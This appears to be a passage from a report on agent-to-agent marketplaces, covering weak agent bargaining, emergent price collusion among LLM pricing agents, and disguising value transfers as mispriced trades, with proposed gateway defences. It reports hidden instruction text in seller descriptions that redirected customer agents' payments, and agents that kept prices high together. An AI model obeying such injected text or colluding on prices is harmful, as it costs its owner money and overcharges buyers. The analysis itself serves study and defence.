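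Agents also tend to buy without comparing offers, so they can't tell whether the one they accept is expensive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Depending on the model and the market, customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

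Some businesses in the simulation hid text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, this often redirected all the payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. An outside service could presumably use the same trick to sell a report worth 10 credits for 100. The log would look the same as for an arranged transfer, but the agent's owner would have lost the money instead of receiving it outside.

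Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well bargain better. But *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) finds that the leading models of its time still had exploitable biases.

### Agents that coordinate prices

In several experiments, agents have kept prices high together without instructions to do so. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work by Fish and colleagues, whose pricing agents charged more than the competitive level and expressed concern about starting price wars. Small changes to the agents' instructions substantially changed how much they charged. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers could message one another. In one simulation, one of three agents would try a higher price and the others would follow. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the outset.

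The effect depends heavily on who is competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured how far prices rose above the level expected if each seller looked only to its immediate profit:

| Sellers | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
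| One patient LLM agent and one simpler learning program | 2% |

These results suggest that a market with many different agents would be fairly competitive. But in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five agents running on GPT-4 kept average prices 12 to 32 percent above the equivalent benchmark. These agents chose how much to produce instead of setting prices. The four largest had 95 percent of the market, so the number of sellers alone is a poor guide to how competitive a market is.

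Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices also depend on how companies set up their agents. In the market they studied, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer, so competition should push the price down to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards the competitive price. The researchers conclude that regulators can't audit such agents by examining only their instructions and underlying models.

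Sellers that coordinate in this way to keep prices high each earn more in the market, whereas an agent that underprices its data at 10 credits loses 90, and only its owner gains, elsewhere. The pricing experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether agents would arrange such a transfer by themselves.

Inflated prices matter especially to anyone who wants to use market prices to detect transfers. Suppose a service would cost 100 credits in a competitive market, but three agents have pushed its price up by 36 percent. A gateway operator that takes 136 as the reference price and allows 20 percent either way will accept anything from about 109 to 163. It will refuse an honest sale at 100 and let an overpriced purchase at 160 through.

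### Telling a transfer from a bad bargain

A limited search of research papers found no documented case of owners deliberately mispricing their agents' trades to move value out of an agent economy, though news reports or companies' incident reports might contain one. The closest episode in these experiments was in Project Vend, when Anthropic employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market value, hoping to profit from the difference. However, they were trying to exploit the agent, and nobody was going to pay the shop's owner back.

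Owners have had little reason to misprice their agents' trades, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the method would fail. Agents that trade in ordinary money face no cap on conversion. Even in Project Deal, Anthropic paid out each participant's remaining balance as a gift card, so two colleagues would have gained almost nothing by paying part of a price privately.

If owners did try it, an investigator would have to distinguish their trades from the many bad bargains that agents make honestly. Cheap sales that all go to the same buyer might be a sign, but a buyer who finds an agent underpricing gold will also keep coming back. The operator could instead send test offers. If an agent refuses 80 credits from a stranger and then sells the same data to a regular customer for 10, the sale looks arranged. Even this test could mislead, since Project Vend's agent passed up a $100 offer for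 a $15 drink without any hidden motive.

A better test would be to rerun the negotiation, which a customs service can't do with human traders. Project Deal's four parallel markets show that such reruns are feasible. If an agent sells the same data for between 60 and 110 credits in twenty reruns, poor bargaining probably doesn't explain a recorded price of 10.

The investigator needs the agent's model and instructions to repeat a negotiation. The instructions might contain the order to sell cheaply to a particular buyer. But a marketplace operator may have neither. In Bansal and colleagues' design, each agent runs as an independent program, and the marketplace handles only its searches, messages and payments. A dishonest owner could supply false instructions or replace the model with a simple program that accepts 10 credits from its partner.

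### Defences and their cost to honest trade

A gateway operator could require both sides to file a signed record of every trade. This would work better than mirror statistics do for countries, because both records could carry the same transaction number, so late shipments or mismatched product codes would not create false gaps. The two records would expose a seller that understated its price to avoid a fee while the buyer recorded the full amount. They would miss the sale of data for 10 credits, because both sides would file the same false price, and one company might own both agents.

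To find the $90, the operator would need the owners' bank records. Honest owners would then have to open their accounts to inspection just to let their agents trade. Tomašev and colleagues, however, want agents to disclose less, and recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without showing its budget, which would protect it from sellers who charge whatever a buyer can pay. The technique can also protect privacy by preventing observers from linking an agent's trades over time, but this would stop an operator from adding up 900 small transfers. An agent might be able to prove that its total stays below a limit without revealing each trade, but the total would still depend on the prices it had declared.

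Reference prices would limit how much value each sale could move, as in games. If the gateway refuses prices more than 20 percent away from the data's value of 100 credits, each sale moves at most 20 credits instead of 90. This would work well for standard computing time.

A narrow price band would block a lot of honest trade in unusual goods. The folding bike in Project Deal sold at two prices whose midpoint is $51.50, and a band of 20 percent around that runs from about $41 to $62. Both sales would have been illegal, although neither agent was doing anything wrong. A band of 50 percent would allow both, but it would also let half the value of any sale cross the border.

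Price rules would also have to cover refunds, credits, free samples and some contracts, or owners could use those instead. In Project Vend, an employee proposed fixing a price for onions months in advance, with one side later paying the other the difference between that price and the market price. For 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a market price of $0.80 would have cost the shop $60. The shop's agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that American law bans such contracts for onions. Two owners could set the fixed price too low on purpose, and the payment would look like an ordinary loss.

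An operator could also limit the net value that each owner sends out across all its trades. With a limit of 50 credits a day, the gateway would refuse the sale of data worth 100 credits for 10, because the owner would be sending out a net 90 credits. But this works only if the operator knows what the data is worth. If it accepts the recorded price, it counts 10 credits going out and 10 coming in, and the trade appears balanced.

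The operator could avoid part of this problem by looking at losses. An agent that buys data for 100 credits and resells it for 10 has lost 90, whatever the data is worth. Limiting such losses would catch owners who drain credits through resale, but not those whose agents sell data they produced themselves.

Either limit would also affect honest owners. A new business may give away samples, a charity may share data for free, and a supplier that delivers today and collects payment next month will exceed the limit in the meantime. The limit must apply to owners rather than to individual agents, since an owner with 20 unconnected agents could otherwise send out 1,000 credits a day. Every honest user would therefore have to prove who they are, even to run a disposable agent for one errand.

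The operator can hold a suspicious trade for review instead of refusing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers flag unusual activity, a second automated system place temporary holds, and human experts review the hardest cases. A hold harms an honest seller less than a refusal if the product keeps its value, but a current market price may be worthless by the time a reviewer releases it. Like the researchers who looked for gold sales in Lineage, the reviewers would have no record of outside payments to check their decisions against.

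A pilot could measure this before any real money was at risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying agent economies on a small scale under supervision, such as to manage a university's energy use. The organisers could secretly ask some owners to move credits out through mispriced trades and pay them outside, while other owners traded as usual. Knowing which trades were transfers, the organisers could count how many each defence caught and how many honest sales it blocked.
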